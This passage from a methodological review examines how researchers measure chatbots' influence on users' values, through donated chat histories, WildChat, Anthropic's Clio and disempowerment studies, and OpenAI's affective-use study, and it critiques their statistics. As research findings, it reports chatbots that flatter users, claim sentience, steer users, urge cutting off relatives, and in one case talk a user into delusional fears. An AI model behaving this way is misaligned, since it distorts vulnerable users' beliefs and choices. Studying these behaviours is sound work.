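The published poster describes the method in much more detail than it describes the chatbots. Its most useful finding is that the researchers' notes often missed subtle emotional dynamics that the team could see in the full conversations. If researchers writing soon after a session overlook these dynamics, participants in a diary study probably do too. The team also found the conversations hard to interpret unless the reader had used the same chatbot. Because everyone used the chatbots over the same ten days, differences between their experiences were less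 likely to come from software updates.

*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) credits Cho and colleagues with showing that first-person use produces data that surveys and observational studies cannot capture. But Cho and colleagues did not run a survey or an observational study for comparison. Their reactions are also a poor guide to those of ordinary users. They worked in a university design department and talked to assigned chatbots on a schedule, knowing that they would analyse every session, whereas an ordinary user might open the app because she can't sleep after an argument with her husband. Five days with each chatbot is too short to show a change in values.

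Other researchers have checked their own experience against other people's. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* draws on a record of two months' use of Liv, an AI agent that the researcher built and added to an existing WhatsApp group, and on later interviews with twelve members of the group. *Digital Mirrors* (Kouros and Papa, 2024) combines one researcher's use of Replika with observation of forums on Reddit, Discord and Facebook, and interviews with four daily users.

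Kouros and Papa also examined Replika's interface. Users had to pay to set their relationship to anything other than friendship. The app's rating prompt asked how things were going with the companion, by name, instead of asking users to rate the app. Personal use is good evidence of how a product works, even if the researcher is not a typical user, but it is much weaker evidence of how the product affects other people.

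Some researchers have used a chatbot for much longer. In the Maclean's article *An AI Became My Best Friend*, a digital anthropologist describes spending nearly three years telling a chatbot her deepest secrets and asking it for advice. That is long enough for her values to change, but like Ines in December, she would be judging the change by priorities that the chatbot may have shaped.

Cho and colleagues had not planned to read each other's full conversations, and they suspect that people who expected this from the start would censor themselves. They also think such access would be difficult, if not impossible, in a study with outside participants. That may be too pessimistic, since most participants in Chen and Hiniker's study of AI romance agreed to share some of their conversations.

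## Chat histories donated by users

Many people have years of conversations saved in their chatbot accounts. In a data donation study, they get a copy from the company and give it to researchers. Unlike a diary, a chat history needs no planning. If a participant told her chatbot in January that she was looking forward to Sunday lunch, her history still contains the dated message, which she wrote before anyone thought of studying her. Researchers who first meet her in December can therefore use her history as a baseline.

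### From request to donation

European donation studies rely on the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. As Hase, Ausloos and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fulfilling data access obligations*, Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company processes about them, and they don't have to give a reason. Article 12 requires the company to make the data easy to access and understand, and the company has 30 days to comply. The right belongs to the user, so researchers depend on each participant to make the request. Researchers' own rights to request data come from a different law, the Digital Services Act.

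For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 ChatGPT users with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity each through Prolific, a site that pays research participants. Participants followed written instructions to request their data, then uploaded it to the team's donation site. They had to include their conversations but could leave out other files, such as images. The team did not collect the file with their name and contact details. Participants earned $5 for the conversations, $2 for a survey and up to $5 for the other files. Half of them lived in the United States, where the GDPR usually doesn't apply, but they could presumably use the same export tool.

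The export contains both sides of every conversation. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), which uses the same donations, lists other details in the export, including the time of each message, the model that wrote each reply and any ratings the user gave. The model's name is particularly useful because it lets a researcher check whether a change in the user began before or after a software update.

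Many people who agree to donate never manage it. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites a study of more than 900 German Facebook users in which about 80% were willing to donate but only a third of those succeeded. Hase and colleagues collected the problems researchers had in twelve donation projects, all on social media and similar platforms. Some platforms accepted requests only through a web browser, even from people who used the app, and some download links expired after four days. Such obstacles can exclude people who are less confident with technology, and demands for proof of identity can put off those who worry most about privacy.

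*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) offers some evidence that people who donate data use chatbots about as much as those who don't. It followed 767 established ChatGPT users, 425 of whom later donated their Prolific records as well. Donors and non-donors had both sent ChatGPT a median of 1.18 messages a day. But the researchers already had ChatGPT data for all 767, so the comparison leaves out people who would never share it.

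The same study found that 76.5% of eligible donors used another AI service more than once a month, but it did not collect their histories from those services. If Ines had moved her evening conversations to another app in June, her ChatGPT history would make it look as if she had stopped thinking about her family.

Participants should know what they are agreeing to before they download anything. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), participants received the export instructions only after reading that researchers wanted their full history, that some risk of a confidentiality breach remained, and that they could withdraw at any time. This matters because people regard their chat histories as private. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents rated chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive. But few donors can remember everything they typed over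 two years, so even after reading these disclosures, most don't know everything they are agreeing to share.

### Preparing the text

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat histories of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. The team used software to find names, email addresses and phone numbers, and replaced them with invented ones so that the conversations stayed readable. The Human Line Project, a non-profit for people emotionally harmed by AI, passed on some of the histories and had the identifiers removed before the researchers saw the text.

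Researchers also have to decide which version of a conversation to read. ChatGPT stores each conversation as a tree, and a new branch starts whenever the user asks for another reply or edits an earlier message. Moore and colleagues kept one branch, normally the one marked as current in the export. They also dropped hidden messages, such as internal instructions, although these can affect the replies.

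Keeping only a single branch of the conversation makes sense for counting messages, but it discards evidence about who influenced whom. Suppose Ines asked three times for a new answer about the promotion and continued with the one that advised her to refuse. The single branch would show that advice without the other answers, so a researcher would need the full tree to see that she chose it.

### A codebook applied by a model

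Five members of Moore's team began drafting the codebook by reading samples from the chat histories and three complete histories. They also consulted clinical questionnaires on psychosis and worked with a psychiatrist. Over three rounds, people and a language model labelled the same messages, and the team revised the definitions where the labels differed. The team started with 53 draft codes and ended with 28.

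Each code comes with rules for what to include and exclude. One applies when the chatbot claims a unique connection with the user. "I'm the only one who gets you" counts, but "You're my everything" does not, because it makes no comparison with other people. None of the 28 codes describes what the user cares about. In Ines's case, a researcher would need codes such as "treats a family commitment as optional", applied to both sides of the conversation to see whether Ines or the chatbot did so first.

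The team used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to label 391,562 messages for 28 codes because there were too many to label by hand. For each code, the model read one message and the three before it, then returned an explanation, supporting quotations and a score from 0 to 10. Most codes required a score of at least 7 to count as a match, but the codes about self-harm and violence, and a few others, required at least 9.

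Three earlier messages are usually enough to recognise flattery, but not to recognise a gradual change. If a chatbot mentioned Ines's parents a little less sympathetically each month, every message might look too ordinary to label.

### Checking the model with kappa

Moore and colleagues tested the model's labels on 560 messages. For each code, they took ten messages that the model had flagged and ten chosen at random. Three people labelled each message without seeing the model's answer, and the majority determined the final label.

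| | People: yes | People: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 183 | 116 | 299 |
| Model: no | 8 | 253 | 261 |
| Total | 191 | 369 | 560 |

The model and the majority agreed on 436 messages, or 77.9%. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. The model said yes to 53.4% of the messages and people to 34.1%, so if their answers were unrelated, both would say yes 18.2% of the time and both would say no 30.7% of the time. That makes 48.9% agreement by chance. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the annotators actually covered:

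kappa = (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489) ≈ 0.57

Without intermediate rounding, the result is 0.566. Agreement among the human annotators was 0.613, measured with a version of kappa for more than two people. The model therefore seems almost as reliable as a person, although it was compared with a majority vote, which is easier to match because it smooths out individual mistakes.

The model flagged 116 messages that people rejected and missed only eight that they accepted. On the 280 randomly chosen messages, agreement rose to 87.1% but kappa fell to 0.448, because most codes are absent from most messages, so two annotators who nearly always answer no will often agree by chance. The model flagged 49 of these messages, about twice the 25 that people flagged, and people accepted only 19 of the 49.

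Its reliability also varied greatly between codes:

| Chatbot behaviour | Average share of a chatbot's messages | Flags that people confirmed | Kappa, model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 | 0.886 |
| Expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 | 0.898 |
| Praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 | 0.500 |
| Restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 | 0.355 |
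| Gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 | 0.237 |

Each row depends on only 20 checked messages, but the figure for sentience is clearly more trustworthy than the one for grand significance. People also agreed poorly with each other about grand significance, with a kappa of 0.167. For the most sensitive codes, two researchers read every user message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts.

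### What the 19 histories contain

Moore and colleagues report sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as more than 80%. Their broad definition of sycophancy includes praise and restating what the user said, which a good listener might also do, so in many of these messages the chatbots may not have been less accurate in order to please the user.

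Individual conversations can provide stronger evidence. One user was discussing whether the AI had become conscious, and shared articles and the opinions of people they knew as evidence that it had not. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. A researcher could reasonably argue that these replies damaged the user's deliberation, whatever the company intended.

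In 18 of the 19 histories, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, and all 19 users treated it as sentient at some point. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as the average across all the histories to do so within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. That average includes the histories of people who mostly discussed physics, so the ratios partly reflect that some users had romances with their chatbots and others didn't.

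For each code, Moore and colleagues also estimated how many messages remained in a conversation after a message with that code, compared with a message at the same relative position without it. The rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after claims of sentience.

The result shows that romantic messages and claims of sentience are more common in long conversations, but it does not establish that they keep people talking. Once a message's relative position is fixed, the number of messages left depends only on the conversation's total length. A message 40% of the way through a conversation of 100 messages has 60 left after it, and one at the same point in a conversation of 1,000 has 600. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that such messages could be a cause or a result of heavy use. The analysis also did not separate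 differences between users from differences among one user's conversations, and one person supplied 31% of all the messages.

### Why these cases cannot show frequency or cause

Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported psychological harm, and excluded chat histories with no sign of delusions. This is a good way to learn what happens in severe cases. Journalists had confirmed some of the real-life events, and many of the same people gave Yang and colleagues interviews that matched their histories. However, the two studies overlap too much to count as separate evidence.

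This design can't be used to estimate how often chatbots harm people, because nobody knows how many users the 19 came from. Recruiting 100 more people who had been harmed would not solve this. The frequencies of behaviour within the histories can't be generalised to ordinary use either, especially as the team chose codes partly because they were common in this material.

The study also cannot show what caused the delusions, because it has no comparison group. If 18 in every 19 heavy users who came to no harm had also seen their chatbot claim to be sentient, we could learn nothing from those claims about who gets hurt. The claims would be an important lead if only 2 in 19 had seen them.

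Medical researchers deal with this by running a case-control study, which adds a control group of similar people who did not have the outcome. With controls, Moore and colleagues could test whether claims of sentience were more common in the histories of people who were harmed. They still couldn't tell how common the harm was, because the researchers decide how many cases to include. Cause and effect might also run the other way, since someone already becoming delusional may keep asking the chatbot whether it is alive.

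Knowing the order of events would help with that last problem. Eleven of the 19 histories have dates, and each of those covers at least 346 days. One user began by asking for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character played by the chatbot. A researcher could compare what users said about work, family and money in the early months with what they said later. Moore and colleagues labelled messages one at a time and did not make that comparison.

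### Three hundred longer-term users

Karnam and colleagues collected ChatGPT histories from 300 people who had not reported any harm. The dataset, InVivoGPT, has about 138,000 conversations and 825,000 turns from December 2022 to January 2026, where a turn is one user message and one reply. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the topic of each conversation, the role the user gave ChatGPT, and several other features.

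Use became more personal over time. In May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, about 40% of participants treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once a month. By mid-2025, nearly 70% did. Companion use rose from 5.7% to only 9.1% of the average participant's messages, so most people still used ChatGPT mainly as an adviser or assistant.

The share of ChatGPT's replies with humanlike language, such as saying "I" or expressing feelings, doubled from about 30% to 60%, while the share of users' messages that treated ChatGPT as human stayed between 20% and 30%. If users had simply picked up ChatGPT's manner, their share should have risen too. But the label for users' messages mostly detected the word "you", which is a poor indicator of how users see a chatbot. Because the labels are so broad, the 300 histories also can't serve as a comparison group for Moore's 19.

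Karnam and colleagues use the term "steering" for when ChatGPT ends a reply with a question or suggestion and the user goes along with it. The share of conversations with at least one instance of steering rose from about 11% before GPT-4o to almost 50% afterwards. This might mean users had become much more willing to go along with ChatGPT's questions and suggestions.

A conversation can also pass this test simply by being longer. Suppose the chance that a user follows a suggestion is always 10% per turn. The share of conversations with at least one followed suggestion is then one minus the chance that it never happens:

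- after three turns, 1 − 0.9³ = 27%
- after six turns, 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47%

Doubling the length takes the share from about a quarter to nearly a half, although nobody has become any easier to steer.

Karnam and colleagues do not adjust the rise for conversation length, although longer conversations offer more chances for steering. Conversations with steering also grew longer over the same period, which they interpret as a sign that steering deepens conversations. Length is probably not the whole explanation, because their plot of the share of individual turns in which users followed a suggestion also rises after GPT-4o. However, the figures of 11% and almost 50% refer to conversations, and they give no equivalent figures for turns in the text.

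The simple formula cannot show how much of the rise is due to conversation length. Across the whole dataset, users followed a suggestion in 18.3% of turns, and conversations averaged six turns. From these averages, the formula predicts at least one followed suggestion in about 70% of conversations, but the actual figure was 30.1%. Followed suggestions must cluster in certain conversations, and a few very long ones pull up the average length. The team could run a better test with its existing data by comparing conversations of the same length before and after GPT-4o.

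The label also covers very different kinds of influence. Ines follows ChatGPT's lead when it asks how many people are coming to dinner and she answers "four", but also when it suggests that she stop going to dinner with her parents and she agrees. Researchers interested in values would have to separate requests for information from suggestions about what to do.

On a hand-checked sample, GPT-4o labelled steering correctly 75% of the time. The two main human annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.834, and Karnam and colleagues conclude from the closeness of such figures that the tasks were almost as hard for people as for the model. But kappa is corrected for chance and accuracy isn't, so comparing them directly understates how far the model was behind.

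Finally, the donors had all kept using ChatGPT, because anyone who tried it in 2023 and soon gave up could not meet the entry requirements. Growing use is therefore partly a result of how the sample was selected. The share of conversations about programming was 52% lower with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, and the share about health was 33% higher. Some people may have begun to trust ChatGPT with their health, while others may have moved their programming to another service.

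### Donated histories and WildChat

The main public alternative is WildChat, a collection of conversations from a third-party website that gave people access to OpenAI's models. The website's users knew in advance that it would share what they wrote. Karnam and colleagues compared their donors with 300 WildChat users, drawn at random from the 837 who met the same requirements of 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

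| | 300 WildChat users | 300 InVivoGPT donors |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 125,495 | 138,231 |
| Turns | 327,597 | 825,672 |
| Average turns per conversation | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Average period of activity | 333 days | 714 days |

Donated histories are much better than datasets like WildChat for following one person over time. Around 95% of WildChat's 2.6 million users appear in only one conversation, so researchers could track the priorities of relatively few of them. Donors also wrote most of their messages with no study in mind, which largely avoids reactivity.

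Karnam and colleagues argue that WildChat's users may have behaved differently because they knew their chats would be shared. That is likely, but the table cannot measure the effect because WildChat is also a different website with different users. Some of them may have used it for quick tasks and had their personal conversations elsewhere.

An important advantage of WildChat is that anyone can check a claim about it. Karnam and colleagues published their code but do not share the donated conversations, which they will delete within three years of the project's end. This protects the donors, but it prevents later researchers from rereading the same conversations with a better codebook.

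### Linking chats to a survey

A chat history contains little information about how someone's life is going, so some researchers combine it with a questionnaire. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who used the companion app Character.AI. For an extra $20, 237 of them also donated chats totaling 464,687 messages. They chose which conversations to share, and a browser extension let them review the text and remove sensitive passages on their own computers.

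The survey and the chats gave quite different results. Only 11.8% of participants named companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but 51.0% described the relationship with words such as "friend" or "partner". Among donors, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a model classified as companionship. Zhang and colleagues also report that only 47.8% of donors who had not named companionship as their main use had such a conversation. Both figures could be right only if about 86% of donors had named companionship, so one of them is probably wrong or uses a different definition.

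People may have underreported companionship in the survey, but the chats could also exaggerate it because much of the activity on Character.AI is role-play. When a user writing as a prince tells a goblin girl that he is afraid and alone, the text looks like a request for comfort, but the user may not want any. The survey lets researchers ask users whether they were seeking comfort for themselves.

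People who mainly sought companionship reported lower well-being (a coefficient of −0.48), and the link was stronger among those who used the chatbots more intensively or revealed more about themselves. Well-being was also lower among people whose donated chats included a larger share of companionship conversations. Because the two sources agree, the result is less likely to come only from how people answered one survey question. But like Manoli and colleagues' survey, this one measured everyone only once, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim to know whether companions make people unhappier.

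The paper also includes a statistical correction for differences between donors and non-donors, based on each person's estimated chance of donating. The estimate used age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used the app. A separate analysis in the same paper found that donors had lower well-being, revealed more about themselves and used the chatbots less intensively. The correction left out all three differences, so it may not have removed much of the bias.

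Researchers could use this design, with small changes, to study values. Participants could complete the Schwartz questionnaire twice, a year apart, and donate their complete chat histories at the end. Researchers could then check whether people whose priorities had changed had discussed those priorities with the chatbot, and whether the user or the chatbot raised them first.

### People who never agreed to take part

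Ines can consent to share her own messages, but her sister, her parents and the patients on her ward have not consented. Karnam and colleagues found information about family or friends in 12.8% of turns. A donor may have told the chatbot about a brother's debts or a friend's affair, and the brother or friend will probably never learn that researchers have read about it.

Removing names gives these people limited protection. If Ines writes about the surgeon on her ward who was suspended in March, any colleague would know who she meant. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* goes further and removes details such as places from the prompts it quotes. It also applies the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that information should move only in ways that suit the setting in which someone shared it. By that standard, the sister has a complaint even if nobody identifies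 her, because what she told Ines about her marriage has reached a chatbot company and a university.

Sometimes even the user cannot consent to donating their chat history. Moore and colleagues accepted histories from relatives as well as users, and one of the 19 people had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

Researchers can limit who has access to the chats. Zhang and colleagues summarised the raw chats with a model on their own server and sent only the summaries to GPT-4o for classification. Karnam and colleagues used GPT-4o directly, reasoning that OpenAI already had the conversations. Moore and colleagues used a Google model on conversations that were mostly with ChatGPT, which gave a second company access to the text, though with identifiers removed.

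Hase and colleagues describe tools that run on the donor's own device and extract only the data a study needs, so the full history never leaves the device. Such a tool could count how often Ines mentioned her parents each month without revealing what she wrote about them, but the researcher couldn't tell an affectionate message from a resentful one. Asking her to delete every conversation about other people would protect them better, but it would also remove most of what she wrote about Sunday lunch.

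## Conversation analysis by AI companies

AI companies already store their users' conversations, so their researchers don't need to ask anyone to donate a chat history. They can study millions of conversations, including those of people who would never volunteer for a study or post on a forum. But users have not invited company staff to read about private matters such as their marriages, and no team could read that much text. Companies therefore have language models read the conversations, and their researchers see only labels, counts and summaries.

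### How Clio works

Anthropic calls its tool for this Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations". Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it turns conversations into descriptions of groups of conversations. Suppose Ines asks Claude whether it would be selfish to skip Sunday lunch. Clio would process her conversation in four steps:

1. A model writes a short description of the conversation without private details, such as "User asks whether to miss a regular family gathering". Software adds simple facts, such as the number of turns.
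2. Clio converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then sorts the embeddings into groups, called clusters.
3. A model looks at a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a summary, perhaps "Decide how much time to give to family".
4. Clio arranges the clusters, often thousands of them, under broader headings for analysts to browse.

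To study a particular problem, researchers can first use a cheap model to screen out irrelevant conversations and a stronger model to classify the rest, for example by how serious the problem is.

Clio also discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations. Another model then removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information, including details that would identify a small village or business. In a test on 5,000 conversations, none of the final clusters contained private information. Tamkin and colleagues offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy, which is hard to give for free text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), by outside researchers, describes extracting private information from Clio's summaries.

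To test accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations fit less neatly into one category. In an appendix to an earlier study, Anthropic notes that a single conversation about trouble at work can include advice about a colleague, career coaching and signs of burnout.

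Clio is fast and cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, less than many studies pay one interviewee. However, clustering separates each conversation from the person who had it. An analyst might learn that thousands of people asked about family duties in one week, but not whether any of them had asked the same question months earlier and taken the answer differently.

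### Potential and actual disempowerment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues used Clio to study 1,499,397 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for signs of situational disempowerment, their term for distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions. The term covers how people see and respond to their situation, so a prisoner can be empowered in this sense and a millionaire disempowered.

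Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, which distorts a belief. It could pressure them into ranking economic needs above the nature they care about, which distorts a value judgment. Or it could write a public comment for them that misstates their position, which distorts an action.

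A transcript seldom shows what someone's values were beforehand, so the team mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these distortions. They compare it to a doctor's influence over a patient, which creates potential for harm even if the doctor uses it well. They count disempowerment as *actualised* only when the conversation contains signs that the distortion happened, such as a user saying they sent a message the chatbot wrote and wish they hadn't.

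Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out about 93% of the conversations, mostly technical work and simple factual questions, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these for the three kinds of potential. It also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability. The table shows the scale for value judgments, with rates from the summary on Anthropic's website.

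| Potential | What happens in the conversation | Example from the instructions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | the chatbot helps the user work out their own values | a user thinking about a break-up hears that only they can decide | most conversations |
| Mild | the user sometimes asks for a verdict but stays in charge | the chatbot tells a user that it was wrong to ignore someone after three dates | 1 in 70 |
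| Moderate | the user regularly checks right and wrong with the chatbot, or gets one very confident verdict on a major decision | the chatbot tells a user to obey their parents and study engineering instead of art | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | the user treats the chatbot's judgment as better than their own | a user asks more than 40 times whether they are a good person | 1 in 2,100 |

One cluster closely matches Ines's case. In its summary, users asked whether they were selfish or owed a relative something, and a chatbot told them they "don't owe them anything". Many then made major decisions about confronting relatives or cutting off contact. But a model wrote the summary to describe many conversations, and Sharma and colleagues found during development that such summaries did not always match the transcripts.

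The instructions also exclude a potentially important kind of influence. The model should not count it as value distortion when the chatbot only agrees with a value judgment the user has already expressed. Ines might say every Sunday that she is tired of living for her parents, and Claude might warmly agree every time, but none of these conversations would count. Yet repeated agreement could turn a passing mood into a settled priority, much as in the amplifier effect proposed by Pang and colleagues.

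### Rates, checks and user approval

Severe potential for distortion was rare, appearing in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs (0.076%), 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues point out that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

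Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. (The chart description on Anthropic's website gives about 9.5% for relationships and lifestyle.) Software appeared in around 40% of all conversations, so an overall average greatly understates the risk in personal conversations.

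The evidence that the ratings are accurate is fairly limited. One person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings to compare with the model's. The model matched 74.3% of them exactly and came within one level of 96.3%, but on a four-level scale, two raters choosing at random would be within one level of each other 62.5% of the time. With only one human rater, nobody can tell how well two people would have agreed, and agreement between people was a serious problem for some of the codes used by Moore and colleagues. The rater and the model could also share a misunderstanding, because the team wrote the instructions with the help of another Claude model that questioned a researcher about where to draw the lines.

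Screening also missed some cases. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, Haiku discarded 11.7% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion. These flaws could change the rates somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain such a large gap between relationships and software.

The team also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. About 80% of the ratings were positive. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of positive ratings than this baseline, and the pattern held across topics. People who send ratings are an unusual group, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. Still, if users had found these conversations unpleasant, their ratings should have shown it.

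This result bears on the incentives discussed by Carroll and colleagues, because companies can use such ratings in training. Sharma and colleagues tested one part of that process, a preference model, which predicts which replies people will like. Developers use its scores as a reward when they train a chatbot. The team wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to select among the answers. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the answers in general, so this reward did not clearly encourage or discourage the behaviour. Interviews and donated chats cannot provide this kind of evidence, because it requires access to the company's training tools.

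Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the rise was gradual and the team does not attribute it to them. As models improve, users may send fewer ratings about broken code, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample even if those conversations had not changed.

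### No detected case of a distorted value

After measuring the potential for distortion, the team looked for distortions that had actually happened. The model could record one only if the conversation contained evidence of it.

| Distortion | What the user's messages must show | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | the user has adopted or deepened a false belief because of the chatbot, or acted on one | 0.048% (about 720) |
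| Action | the user did something because of the chatbot and regrets it or sees that it wasn't their own judgment | 0.018% (about 270) |
| Value judgment | the user took on a value because of the chatbot and later regrets or rejects it for that reason | none |

The rules for beliefs are looser than those for the other two. A user who writes "you've opened my eyes" about a false conspiracy theory can count immediately, even if they express no regret. Most users in this group still believed what the chatbot had told them.

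For a value judgment, the conversation must show that the person changed, that the AI contributed, and that the person does not endorse the change, which covers all three questions from the start of this reference. If Ines wrote, "You've changed how I think about my family, and I feel free", the model should not count it, because the instructions classify a change that the user accepts as ordinary moral learning. This reasonably avoids calling every change a harm, but it also excludes the most successful kind of influence, in which the person comes to approve of their new priorities.

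Timing makes such a case even harder to find. Someone who sends a message drafted by the chatbot may get an angry answer within the hour and return to the same conversation to complain. One cluster of regretted actions includes the phrase "I regretted it instantly". Regret about a value usually takes much longer. Ines might decide in March that she owes her parents nothing and regret it three years later, after her father has a stroke. She would probably tell her sister, and if she told Claude, it would probably be in a new conversation. Because the team examined each conversation separately, it could not have connected her regret to the original exchange.

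One conversation also rarely covers enough of a person's life to show a value. Ines might discuss the promotion on Monday, church on Thursday and her parents on Sunday. The AI could answer each narrow question sensibly, and only someone who read the conversations together would see the pattern. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about awareness, comparing such distortion to losing oneself in a relationship and noticing only years later.

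A short calculation shows how little the zero rules out. Suppose a share *p* of all conversations contains a visible case, and the method catches every one. The chance of finding none in *n* conversations is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest value of *p* that would still leave a 5% chance of finding none is about 3/*n*:

3 / 1,499,397 ≈ 0.000002, or 2 per million

So visible cases are very rare, at least in conversations like these. But if only one distorted value in a thousand leads the user to express regret in the same conversation, the limit for all cases, visible or not, is a thousand times higher, at 0.2% of conversations. The one in a thousand is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true share.

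An upper limit of 0.2% is about four times the detected rate for beliefs and eleven times the rate for actions, so the study cannot show that chatbots distort values less often than beliefs or actions. Because the limit applies to each conversation, someone who had 300 conversations in a year would have up to about a 45% chance of at least one case of value distortion (1 − 0.998³⁰⁰), if cases were spread evenly. The true figure could be close to zero.

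Even the limit of 2 per million holds only if the method catches every visible case. The model looked for actual distortions only in conversations it had already rated moderate or severe, which for value judgments meant 7,883 conversations. The team tested its instructions for false beliefs and regretted actions on a handful of real examples, but it couldn't find an example of a distorted value to test, so nobody knows how many such cases the model would recognise. If it caught only half, both limits would double.

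The paper reports that, in the separate sample of rated conversations, users approved of those flagged for distorted values less often than the baseline, so the model must have flagged some. Without a confirmed example, it is hard to know whether those flags were correct. The low approval isn't surprising, since the model should flag a distorted value only when the user regrets it. The same applies to regretted actions. Anthropic's summary contrasts how people view these exchanges at the time with how they view them afterwards, but the definitions produce part of that contrast.

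### Following users over time at OpenAI

OpenAI's main study of emotional use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), has fewer measures related to values, but it did follow individual people. It compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk with the chatbot aloud, with "power users" who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. It also reports a randomised trial.

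A language model first checked transcripts for five broad themes, such as loneliness and dependence. If it found one, it checked for related details, such as pet names or requests for support. The model made about 36 million of these checks on more than 3 million conversations. OpenAI announced the study as an analysis of "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions", which seems to count the checks instead of the conversations. Someone who read only the announcement could think the study covered more than ten times as many conversations as it did.

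Emotional use was concentrated in a small group. Among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, the majority showed most signs of it rarely or never. In the top tenth, some people showed a given sign in more than half of their conversations. Averaging across all users would almost completely hide these people, who may have the most to gain or lose.

The team also sent a short survey to both groups and received 4,076 responses, which it could link to accounts. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend. Among the 400 or so users with both survey answers and suitable conversations, those who considered it a friend showed more signs of affection and support-seeking. This agreement suggests that the labels detect something real, although people who answer a pop-up survey may not be typical users.

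For each power user with at least 14 days of use, Phang and colleagues calculated the daily share of conversations that showed a given sign, then fitted a straight line to those figures to measure change. Most lines were flat or sloped slightly downwards, but a small group of users showed a clear rise. The team knew too little about users' lives to tell whether the rise came from the chatbot or from something else, such as a bereavement.

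The downward slopes are also hard to interpret because people entered the group on a day of unusually heavy use, and few people keep up their most extreme behaviour. If someone joined during the week of a break-up, their conversations would probably become less emotional afterwards whatever ChatGPT did. Following the random sample in the same way would help show how much of the decline comes from selecting people this way.

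None of the labels concerned what people care about, so the study did not directly measure values, but its design could be adapted to do so. OpenAI linked each person's conversations by an internal identifier, and the study stored only the labels, not the text. A company could track a label such as "treats a family commitment as optional" in the same way, then survey those users about whether they endorsed any change. However, the company would then hold a month-by-month record of what each user cares about, which would be very useful to anyone who wanted to manipulate those users.

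### Newer company studies

Later studies by both companies cover more people or more recent models, but they too mostly measure conversations rather than lasting change. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed a random sample of 1 million Claude.ai conversations and found that in roughly 6%, users sought personal guidance, such as whether to take a job or move far away. According to results quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

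Both are subjects in which people often work out what matters to them. If Ines asked Claude about leaving the church, she would be having the kind of conversation in which it was most likely to flatter her. The study still can't show what she would do with the answer.

OpenAI has published estimates for users instead of conversations. According to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*, the company estimates that 0.15% of users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, of whom 0.15% would be 1.2 million people. The 0.15% estimate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's rate of severe attachment, about 1 in 1,200 conversations, because an attached user might have one conversation a week or fifty.

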